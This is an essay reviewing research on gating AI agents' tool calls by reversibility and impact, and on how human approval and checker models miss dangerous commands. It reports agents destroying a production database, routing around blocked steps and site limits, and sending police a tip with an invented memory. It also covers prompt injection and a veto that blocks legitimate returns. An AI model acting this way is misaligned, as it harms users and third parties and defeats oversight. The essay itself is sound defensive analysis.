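In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) count an action as reversible only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. They add a class between compensable and irreversible for actions that take a human, an outside process or unlimited effort to reverse. Their software treats any call it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

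Their own attempt shows how unsettled such labels are. They drafted labels for 536 tools, and one of them then reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help. The reviewer agreed with the draft on only 75 and rated 67 of the other 73 higher. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders would notice a change and who could reverse it. Spacecraft engineers also disagree about labels, but they have to write down such assumptions in a hazard analysis.

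### KAIJU: an impact level set against outside limits

*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes a system in which a language model plans the tool calls and separate software decides whether to run each one. That software bases its decision on four variables, none of which the model controls.

| Variable | Who sets it | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The organisation's policy | Which tools the agent may use, with an optional impact cap for each |
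| Intent | Whoever or whatever starts the task | The highest impact allowed: 0 for a routine scheduled job, 1 for a human operator, 2 for an explicit override |
| Impact | The tool's author | How much the call changes: 0 for reading, 1 for writing, 2 for deleting |
| Clearance | An outside authorisation service | Whether this user may act on this particular resource |

A call runs only if the tool is in scope, the service allows the call, and

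*I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(*σ*, *c*)

Here *I* is the impact of tool *t* with arguments *p*, *σ* is the intent level and *c* is the cap for that tool. If the authorisation service doesn't respond, the gate blocks the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to delete the file /tmp/test.txt in a task with intent 1. Deletion has an impact of 2, so the gate blocks it. Because the impact depends on the arguments, a tool's author can also give one tool different impact levels for different targets. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports an accident in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a working database for a test one and destroyed it. Different levels could have helped here. If the arguments had included the database's address, an impact function could have returned 2 for the working database, whatever the model believed.

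The scale is coarse, though. Files in /tmp are normally temporary, so the blocked deletion would probably have done no harm. Writing has an impact of 1, so the same gate might let the agent overwrite the only copy of a contract. The tool's author could assign a higher level to overwriting, but the function receives only the tool and its arguments, so it can't take backups into account unless the author adds a way to check for them.

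The scale also combines how bad an action could be with how hard it is to reverse. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) keep the two separate in *CASEL*. Each tool has a base severity, which their software multiplies by a factor for the number of records or amount of money involved. A separate reversibility class determines which safeguards are available, such as a trial run for a reversible change or human approval for an irreversible one. In a simulation, replacing these tailored safeguards with a single kind of check raised the share of tasks with a harmful side effect from 7.02% to 15.53%. The simulation relied on assumptions about how well each safeguard works, so it supports the principle of tailoring safeguards more than it supports these figures.

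Guerin and Guerin measured KAIJU's speed and how many tasks it completed, not how much harm it prevented. KAIJU's main strength is its division of authority. A model misled by an attacker can propose a deletion, but it can't raise its own intent level.

### POLAR: no action without a way back

Where KAIJU relies on a declared level, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have software look for a way to undo each call before it runs. The process has five steps:

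1. Before the agent starts work, a person records how the effects of each tool can be reversed, if at all.
2. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, the software rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls already made.
3. It searches the record for a sequence of further calls that would undo the proposed one.
4. It gives each step of that sequence a score from 0 to 1 and takes the lowest as the score of the whole.
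5. If it finds no complete sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it blocks the call and replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal.

A step's score depends on the kind of remedy. In the table, *w* is how confident the record's writer is in that entry, and *L* is the loss that remains after compensation.

| Way back | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the effect | Clearing a flag that the agent has set | *w* |
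| The same tool can reverse it while a condition holds | Changing the baggage on an existing reservation | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another call compensates at a cost | Changing a flight and paying the price difference | *w* × (1 − *L*) |
| None, because the call uses something up | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| None, because the effect leaves the system | Emailing a certificate to a customer | 0 |

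Taking the lowest score is sensible, because if the software averaged the steps, a sequence with ten perfect steps and one impossible one would score 0.91 and pass. But POLAR doesn't simulate the result of the call or test whether the undo would work.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and company, with and without the gate. The table lists the models by their average airline score without the gate, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows how much the gate changed each model's average score for each company.

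| Model | Airline score without the gate | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nemotron-9b | 0.28 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| llama-3.1-8b | 0.29 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| qwen3-8B | 0.35 | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| gemini-flash-lite | 0.37 | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

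The average improved in eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B and qwen3.5-27B did worse. Those two had the highest airline scores without the gate, so the gate probably blocked correct changes. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is discouraging for using such a veto on more capable agents.

In retail, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers legitimately ask for, and this plausibly explains the losses there. An irreversible action can still be exactly what the user wants, just as a spacecraft sometimes has to fire a pyrovalve. Reversibility is therefore a better guide to how much checking a call needs than to whether it should happen.

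Even the airline gains may owe little to the search for a way to undo each action. In a separate comparison with qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues accepted only exact inverses. No airline tool has one, so this version blocked nearly every change. It raised the average score by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080. A weak agent may do better when something stops it from changing bookings. The score also doesn't measure prevented harm, since nobody independently judged whether the blocked calls were dangerous.

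### Six actions

The table applies the reversibility classes to six common actions. "Reach" means who or what the action can affect.

| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Dependence on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's record | Changes nothing | The customer, if the contents get out | Moderate: it matters whether the agent can also send data elsewhere |
| Delete a database that has a backup | Reversible at best | Everyone who relies on the data | High: the backup's age and completeness, and who can restore it |
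| Make a refundable booking | Compensable until the refund deadline | The traveller and the seller | Moderate: the fee, the deadline and the price |
| Send a message that the sender can recall until someone reads it | Reversible for a time, then irreversible | The recipients, and anyone they forward it to | High: the recipient's behaviour decides |
| Make a payment that settles at once | Irreversible without the recipient's cooperation | The payer and the recipient | Low for reversibility, high for severity |
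| Run a program that the agent has written | Unknown | Everything the agent's account can reach | Total |

Deleting a database can lose data even when a backup exists. Suppose an online shop takes 30 orders an hour and backs up its database at 02:00. An agent deletes the database at 14:00, and the shop records new orders in an empty one until an engineer restores the backup at 16:00. The shop loses the 360 orders placed between the backup and the deletion. If the engineer overwrites the new database, the shop also loses the 60 orders placed after the deletion. Waghmare and Sufi found the same effect with text files, where restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later edits in all eight of their test cases. Software that merged the two versions kept the later edits when they were in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both edits changed the same line.

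A backup also has to be independent of the original. In the accident Antipov describes, backups saved only part of the data. If the agent's account can also delete the backup, one mistaken script can destroy both copies, which is a common-cause failure.

The refundable booking fits "compensable" well, but the class leaves out the amount at stake. Suppose the person who writes POLAR's record is fully confident in each entry and sets the loss to the cancellation fee as a share of the price. A €40 bus ticket with a 25% fee scores 0.75, so POLAR blocks a booking that could waste €10. A €9,000 flight with a 10% fee scores 0.9 and goes through, although a mistake would cost €900. Mistakenly cancelling a booking may be worse than mistakenly making one, because the seat may be gone before the agent can rebook it.

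The message is the hardest action to classify because someone outside the system decides when it becomes irreversible. A gate could check whether the recipient has opened it, but the result might be out of date a second later. Waghmare and Sufi are cautious, but probably right, to put any intended delivery to outsiders in their highest class, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

A better solution is to change the tool so that it holds every message for ten minutes before sending it. The user can then cancel within that time, regardless of what the recipient does. Zhai and colleagues argue that only changes of this kind reduce the unavoidable harm from a mistake, because even a better model can't unsend an email.

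### When the agent can run any code

Many agents have a shell, a tool that runs whatever commands the model writes. This could undermine any attempt to sort actions by tool, because a shell can do almost anything. KAIJU classifies shell commands by matching them against patterns, which can catch an obvious deletion command. But the agent could write a program that deletes the same files, then run it with a command that contains only the program's name. Waghmare and Sufi give a subtler example. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

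Better patterns can't fully solve this, because a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether running it will delete a file. A gate can still be safe if it treats every program it can't analyse as irreversible, but it would then constantly stop a coding agent.

Developers can replace the shell with a fixed catalogue of narrow tools, because an action such as "refund order 5172, up to €50" is much easier to classify than "run this program". ECSS's rule on dedicated commands for spacecraft settings follows the same logic.

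This restriction can greatly reduce performance. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared a shell with a catalogue of tools on two sets of simulated office tasks, using two models. On tasks from an imaginary software company, agents with only a shell scored 67–69%, while agents with a catalogue of 60 tools scored about 45%. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, the shell's advantage was 5 to 7 percentage points. Letting the model write programs that could call only the catalogue's tools closed about a third of the gap on the software company tasks for one model and none of it for the other.

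Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where an organisation can isolate the code, and programs limited to the catalogue where its rules require a fixed set of tools. An organisation could also combine the two by giving the agent a shell inside an isolated copy of the system, with no network connection and no passwords for the real one. A faulty program could then destroy only the copy. To affect anything outside, the agent would have to use one of a few narrow tools, such as "publish these files" or "pay this invoice", and engineers could classify these tools in advance much as they classify spacecraft commands.

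A tool that does only one thing can still take open-ended arguments. "Send email" might send a lunch invitation or accept a contract, and "publish these files" might release a spelling correction or a program that deletes customers' data. For such tools, somebody has to examine the content as well as the label.

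## Do arm-and-execute gates work for software agents?

Classifying an agent's calls by consequence prevents harm only if something can stop the dangerous ones. Most spacecraft protections have a rough counterpart in software, but each counterpart is weaker than the original in some way.

| On a spacecraft | Closest counterpart for an agent | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inhibits | The agent's account lacks the password, permission or network connection that the action needs | Another account or tool may reach the same target |
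| Arm, then execute | Software prepares a change and holds it until a separate step releases it | One model can request both steps within a second |
| Prerequisite checks | A program tests recorded facts before it runs a call | Many relevant facts are not on record anywhere |
| Authorisation | A service outside the model decides what each user and task may do | A genuine agent may be following a stranger's instructions |
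| Safe mode | Software ends the task, cancels whatever it hasn't released and alerts a person | The agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle and try something else |

### Taking away the means

A program that refuses a call is not an inhibit by the launch ranges' strict test, because it only controls the thing that acts. Withholding a capability comes closer to being one, and works much like leaving out an arming plug. If an agent's account has no permission to delete the customer database, no request through that account can delete it, however mistaken or malicious.

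The barriers around a software agent, like those on a spacecraft, may or may not be independent. Suppose a company gives its agent a read-only account, blocks the network route to the database and puts a deletion lock on the database itself. These three inhibits are not independent if one administrator's account controls all of them. If somebody runs the agent under that account, that single error removes all three, which is a common-cause failure.

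An open relay in the only wire to a charge blocks every firing signal, but in software there is usually more than one route to the same target. A database may be reachable through a web page, a backup tool and a colleague's script, and people keep adding routes after the safety analysis is finished. Some physical barriers also work for software agents, such as keeping a backup drive disconnected on a shelf, or requiring a person to touch a security key before a payment goes out.

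### Propose, decide, execute

An agent sometimes needs to take a dangerous action, so its owner can't remove every capability. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe a gate that decides case by case in three steps:

1. The model proposes an action, which it must choose from a fixed list of action types.
2. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, applies the organisation's rules to the proposal. It considers who the user is, what the session covers and how sensitive the data is, then permits or refuses the action.
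3. If the program permits the action, separate trusted software turns the proposal into a real tool call. The model never makes privileged calls itself.

KAIJU, with its impact levels and outside limits, has broadly the same form.

The design mainly addresses a weakness in authorisation. A spacecraft can use a secret key to distinguish its operators' commands from a stranger's. A language model usually receives its user's instructions and the text of a web page in a single stream, and nothing in that stream proves where a sentence came from. In Bhattarai and Vu's example, a PDF contains hidden instructions to email a private key to an attacker. The model may propose the email, but the program blocks it because the key is confidential and nobody has approved its release.

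Their security theorem covers a list of action types *A* and a decision rule *σ*. Whatever the model writes, the system will never execute an action that is not in *A*, or one for which

*σ*(action, parameters, context) = deny

The theorem assumes that engineers have implemented the rule correctly. The same input must always give the same decision, every action must pass through the gate, and the gate must not contain a language model.

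This nearly restates the assumptions, so the theorem is most useful as a checklist. The second assumption is probably the hardest to meet, because an agent with a shell and an open network connection can act without going through the gate.

The theorem also takes the rules as given. Suppose a rule permits deleting any database labelled "test", and somebody has put that label on the working database. The gate will permit the deletion, and the theorem will still hold. Bhattarai and Vu state that they don't claim to prevent harm through permitted actions, and that a user who is allowed to send email can still send a harmful message.

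They also concede that gates are hard to design. They recommend strict rules with explicit exceptions. Their proposed targets for future tests are that a gate should block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and reduce task success by less than 10%.

### A check on every write

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple prerequisite check in which an agent had to verify a customer's identity before making a "write", a call that changes something. The agents handled up to 97 simulated customer service tasks for a bank, with another language model playing the customer.

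They compared three designs using the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and gave it the bank documents that each task required. The first design had no gate.

The second divided the conversation into phases, such as greeting, verification, planning and execution. It allowed only certain tools in each phase, and it sent the agent back to verification if the agent reached execution too early.

The third design did not use phases. It intercepted any write the agent proposed before a successful verification and told the agent to verify the customer first.

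| Design | Tasks with a write before verification | Tasks completed correctly | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Gate on phases | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Gate on each write | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

With the gate on each write, none of the agent's 467 writes ran before verification. Task success rose slightly, but this is probably noise, since each design attempted each task only once and repeating some of the runs with this model changed the results by about three tasks.

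The phase gate failed because its software had to infer which phase the conversation was in, and a wrong inference could let a write through without the check. A similar weakness probably caused Mars Polar Lander to crash, since its software relied on a stored conclusion instead of checking the sensors again. The phase design's low success rate is harder to interpret, because the design also restricted the agent's tools and fixed the order of its work.

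A correctly built gate on each write should let through no early writes, so the zero mainly confirms that the software worked. There was also little to prevent, as 4.3% is only four of 93 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from Anthropic, wrote too early in 41.7% of its tasks without a gate, but Lim and colleagues tested the gate on each write only with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The gate's overhead and its effect on success could be quite different with a model that it blocked more often.

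About half the tasks still failed even though every write was properly authorised. An agent can verify the right customer and then change the wrong account. Spacecraft authentication has the same limit, since it can confirm who sent a command but not that the command is correct.

A check like this needs a fact that a program can look up. The bank's system records whether a verification succeeded, but it may have no record of whether the customer understood a fee. Spacecraft engineers can add a sensor when a check needs one, but no sensor can measure what a customer meant, so the software designer has to add a step in which the customer states it.

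### Holding a task's effects until the end

The simplest way to copy arm-and-execute would be to give the agent two tools, "prepare" and "confirm". But as on a spacecraft, the second step adds little protection if it comes from the same mistaken plan as the first.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, put the second step outside the model and apply it to a whole task. Their system works in three stages:

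1. While the agent works, Cordon applies its file changes to a private copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each new step used.
2. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks all the pending changes together against the user's request, the agent's authority and the organisation's rules.
3. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes into the real files and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards them.

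The release is called a commit, a term from databases, and it corresponds to the execute command.

Suppose an agent investigating a computer outage reads log files that happen to contain a secret access key, writes a summary and prepares to post it to a chat channel. Each call is reasonable by itself. Cordon's records connect the message to the summary and the summary to the logs, so the system can treat the message as derived from a secret even if the key no longer appears word for word. A gate that examined only the last call could not trace the message back to the logs.

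Several details resemble spacecraft practice. The check covers the full content of the pending action, as the Shuttle's two-stage commands did, not just whether the system is ready. A person's approval applies to one action, one destination and a limited time. After a crash, Cordon resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. This is close to Williams's advice against automatically retrying irreversible actions.

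Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, including ones that leaked secrets or deleted many files. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. Success rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on one standard set of harmless tasks and stayed at 100% on another, so holding the effects apparently did not reduce success there.

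The average run lengthened from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a person approved every risky workflow. It shortened to 23.6 seconds when the person rejected them, because the agent stopped sooner.

Chen and colleagues built the 45 workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the perfect score is little evidence of how it handles risks that no rule covers. They also limit their guarantees to actions that pass through Cordon and whose effects it can observe, which is the theorem's second assumption.

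Some work can't be held in an outbox either. An agent that negotiates a price by email has to send its first offer before it can read the reply. A long task like this needs several irreversible commits, and the check at each one covers only the steps so far.

### How good an inhibit is a person?

Many agents ask their user to approve a risky call before making it. Designers may count the user as an inhibit, but the launch ranges would not.

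Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve nearly all of its permission requests. Anthropic reports an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so these figures alone don't show that users are careless.

In an experiment described in the later report, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on programming tasks and replaced the text of one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the habituation expected with confirmation prompts on spacecraft.

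The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing a replacement for these prompts that it wanted to introduce, which is a reason for others to repeat the experiment. But even if people actually rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

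An inhibit that fails 86% of the time gives little protection, and adding more of the same kind helps only a little. If three people each independently refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, about 64% of those commands (0.864³) would still be approved by all three.

Users also remove the prompts, which is like leaving a firing circuit armed to avoid arming it each time. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules to approve shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost any program.

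Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Some surely reject a plan because they dislike it, not because they think it's dangerous, so the gap doesn't measure safety directly. Still, it suggests that agents should ask rarely and show the whole change when they do. A commit point is a natural place to ask, because the user can read every proposed deletion and message before the agent deletes or sends anything.

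### A second model as the checker

Anthropic replaces most of these prompts with a second model that reviews risky calls before they run. Anthropic reports that this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, far more than the testers did, and that its performance didn't decline over a long session.

The check is still statistical, whereas the security theorem assumes a fixed program. Anthropic reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The company advises against using the check in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

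Two checks multiply their protection only if they fail independently. The experiment roughly tests this for a person and a model. The model missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of the model's.

| Check | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers alone | 13.6% |
| Model alone | 89.0% |
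| Both, if their errors were independent | 90.5% |
| Both, as measured | 89.6% |

Adding the testers to the model therefore gained about half a percentage point instead of one and a half. Presumably people and models misclassify some of the same commands as harmless.

Two language models are likely to have more in common than a person and a model. They may have learned from much of the same text, and if the same developer made both the agent and the model that checks it, they may also share training methods. A misleading file name or an ambiguous request could then cause both to make the same mistake, much as one design fault can affect two identical chips.

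Anthropic removes some of the shared causes by giving its checking model the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade the checking model with a plausible argument, and hidden instructions on a web page don't reach it directly.

This doesn't fully separate the two models, because both still have to interpret the same user. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR", referring to a proposed code change, and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A second model reading the same words might well make the same mistake.

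A fixed rule would fail in different cases than a model. For example, a program could refuse to overwrite the history unless the user had typed the name of the branch, one of the project's parallel versions. This rule would block some legitimate requests, but no misreading of "clean up" could get past it. Combining a model with a fixed rule should therefore reduce shared errors more than adding another model would.

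### What an agent does after a refusal

When an open relay blocks the current, nothing in the circuit searches for another way to fire the charge. Current can still reach the charge through a damaged wire, but only by accident. A software agent chooses its next call based on the last result, and developers train agents to finish their tasks, so an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to finish.

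This can happen without hostile intent. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When that failed, it tried a public code-sharing site, which would have exposed the report to outsiders. The checking model blocked that step and prompted the user for a decision.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes other cases that got further, in which Claude often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic sorts them into four kinds: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in Claude's own web-reading tool.

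Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember "someone matching the description in the area", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact, but they show a limit on one tool failing to act as an inhibit. The limit blocked only one route to the data, and Claude found another.

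Warning an agent that the stakes are real may not stop it either. In an earlier investigation of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. In some of the original incidents, though, models tried to stop the task.

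Repeated attempts weaken any check that sometimes misses dangerous calls. Suppose a check misses 17% of them, and an agent tries three different calls that would have the same forbidden result. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one call gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. A fixed rule that covers all three calls would block them all.

Ending the task at the first refusal, the obvious remedy, would also end many harmless sessions. In Anthropic's tests, the earlier version of its check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, a session of 200 harmless calls would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) of being ended by a false alarm.

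Claude Code therefore lets the agent continue after a refusal. According to Anthropic, the software tells the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the refusal, and it stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The agent may not follow the instruction, so the limit on refusals is the actual barrier.

Anthropic is stricter where a workaround could do more damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check for attempts to escape a testing environment or probe it aggressively. If the check detects one, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. Cutting off access comes closest to a spacecraft inhibit because it removes the connection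 instead of checking each use of it.

Whether an agent stops or continues after the gate blocks an action can depend on that action's consequence class. The agent can reasonably try another approach if the blocked change would be easy to undo, but if it would be irreversible, ending the task and calling a person is usually worth the lost work.

Even then, a refusal can leave a task half finished, for example after an agent has taken money out of one account but before it has paid it into another. Holding both steps until a single commit reduces this risk. If they can't wait, the designer has to decide beforehand whether the software should complete the transfer, reverse it or hold the money for a person to deal with.
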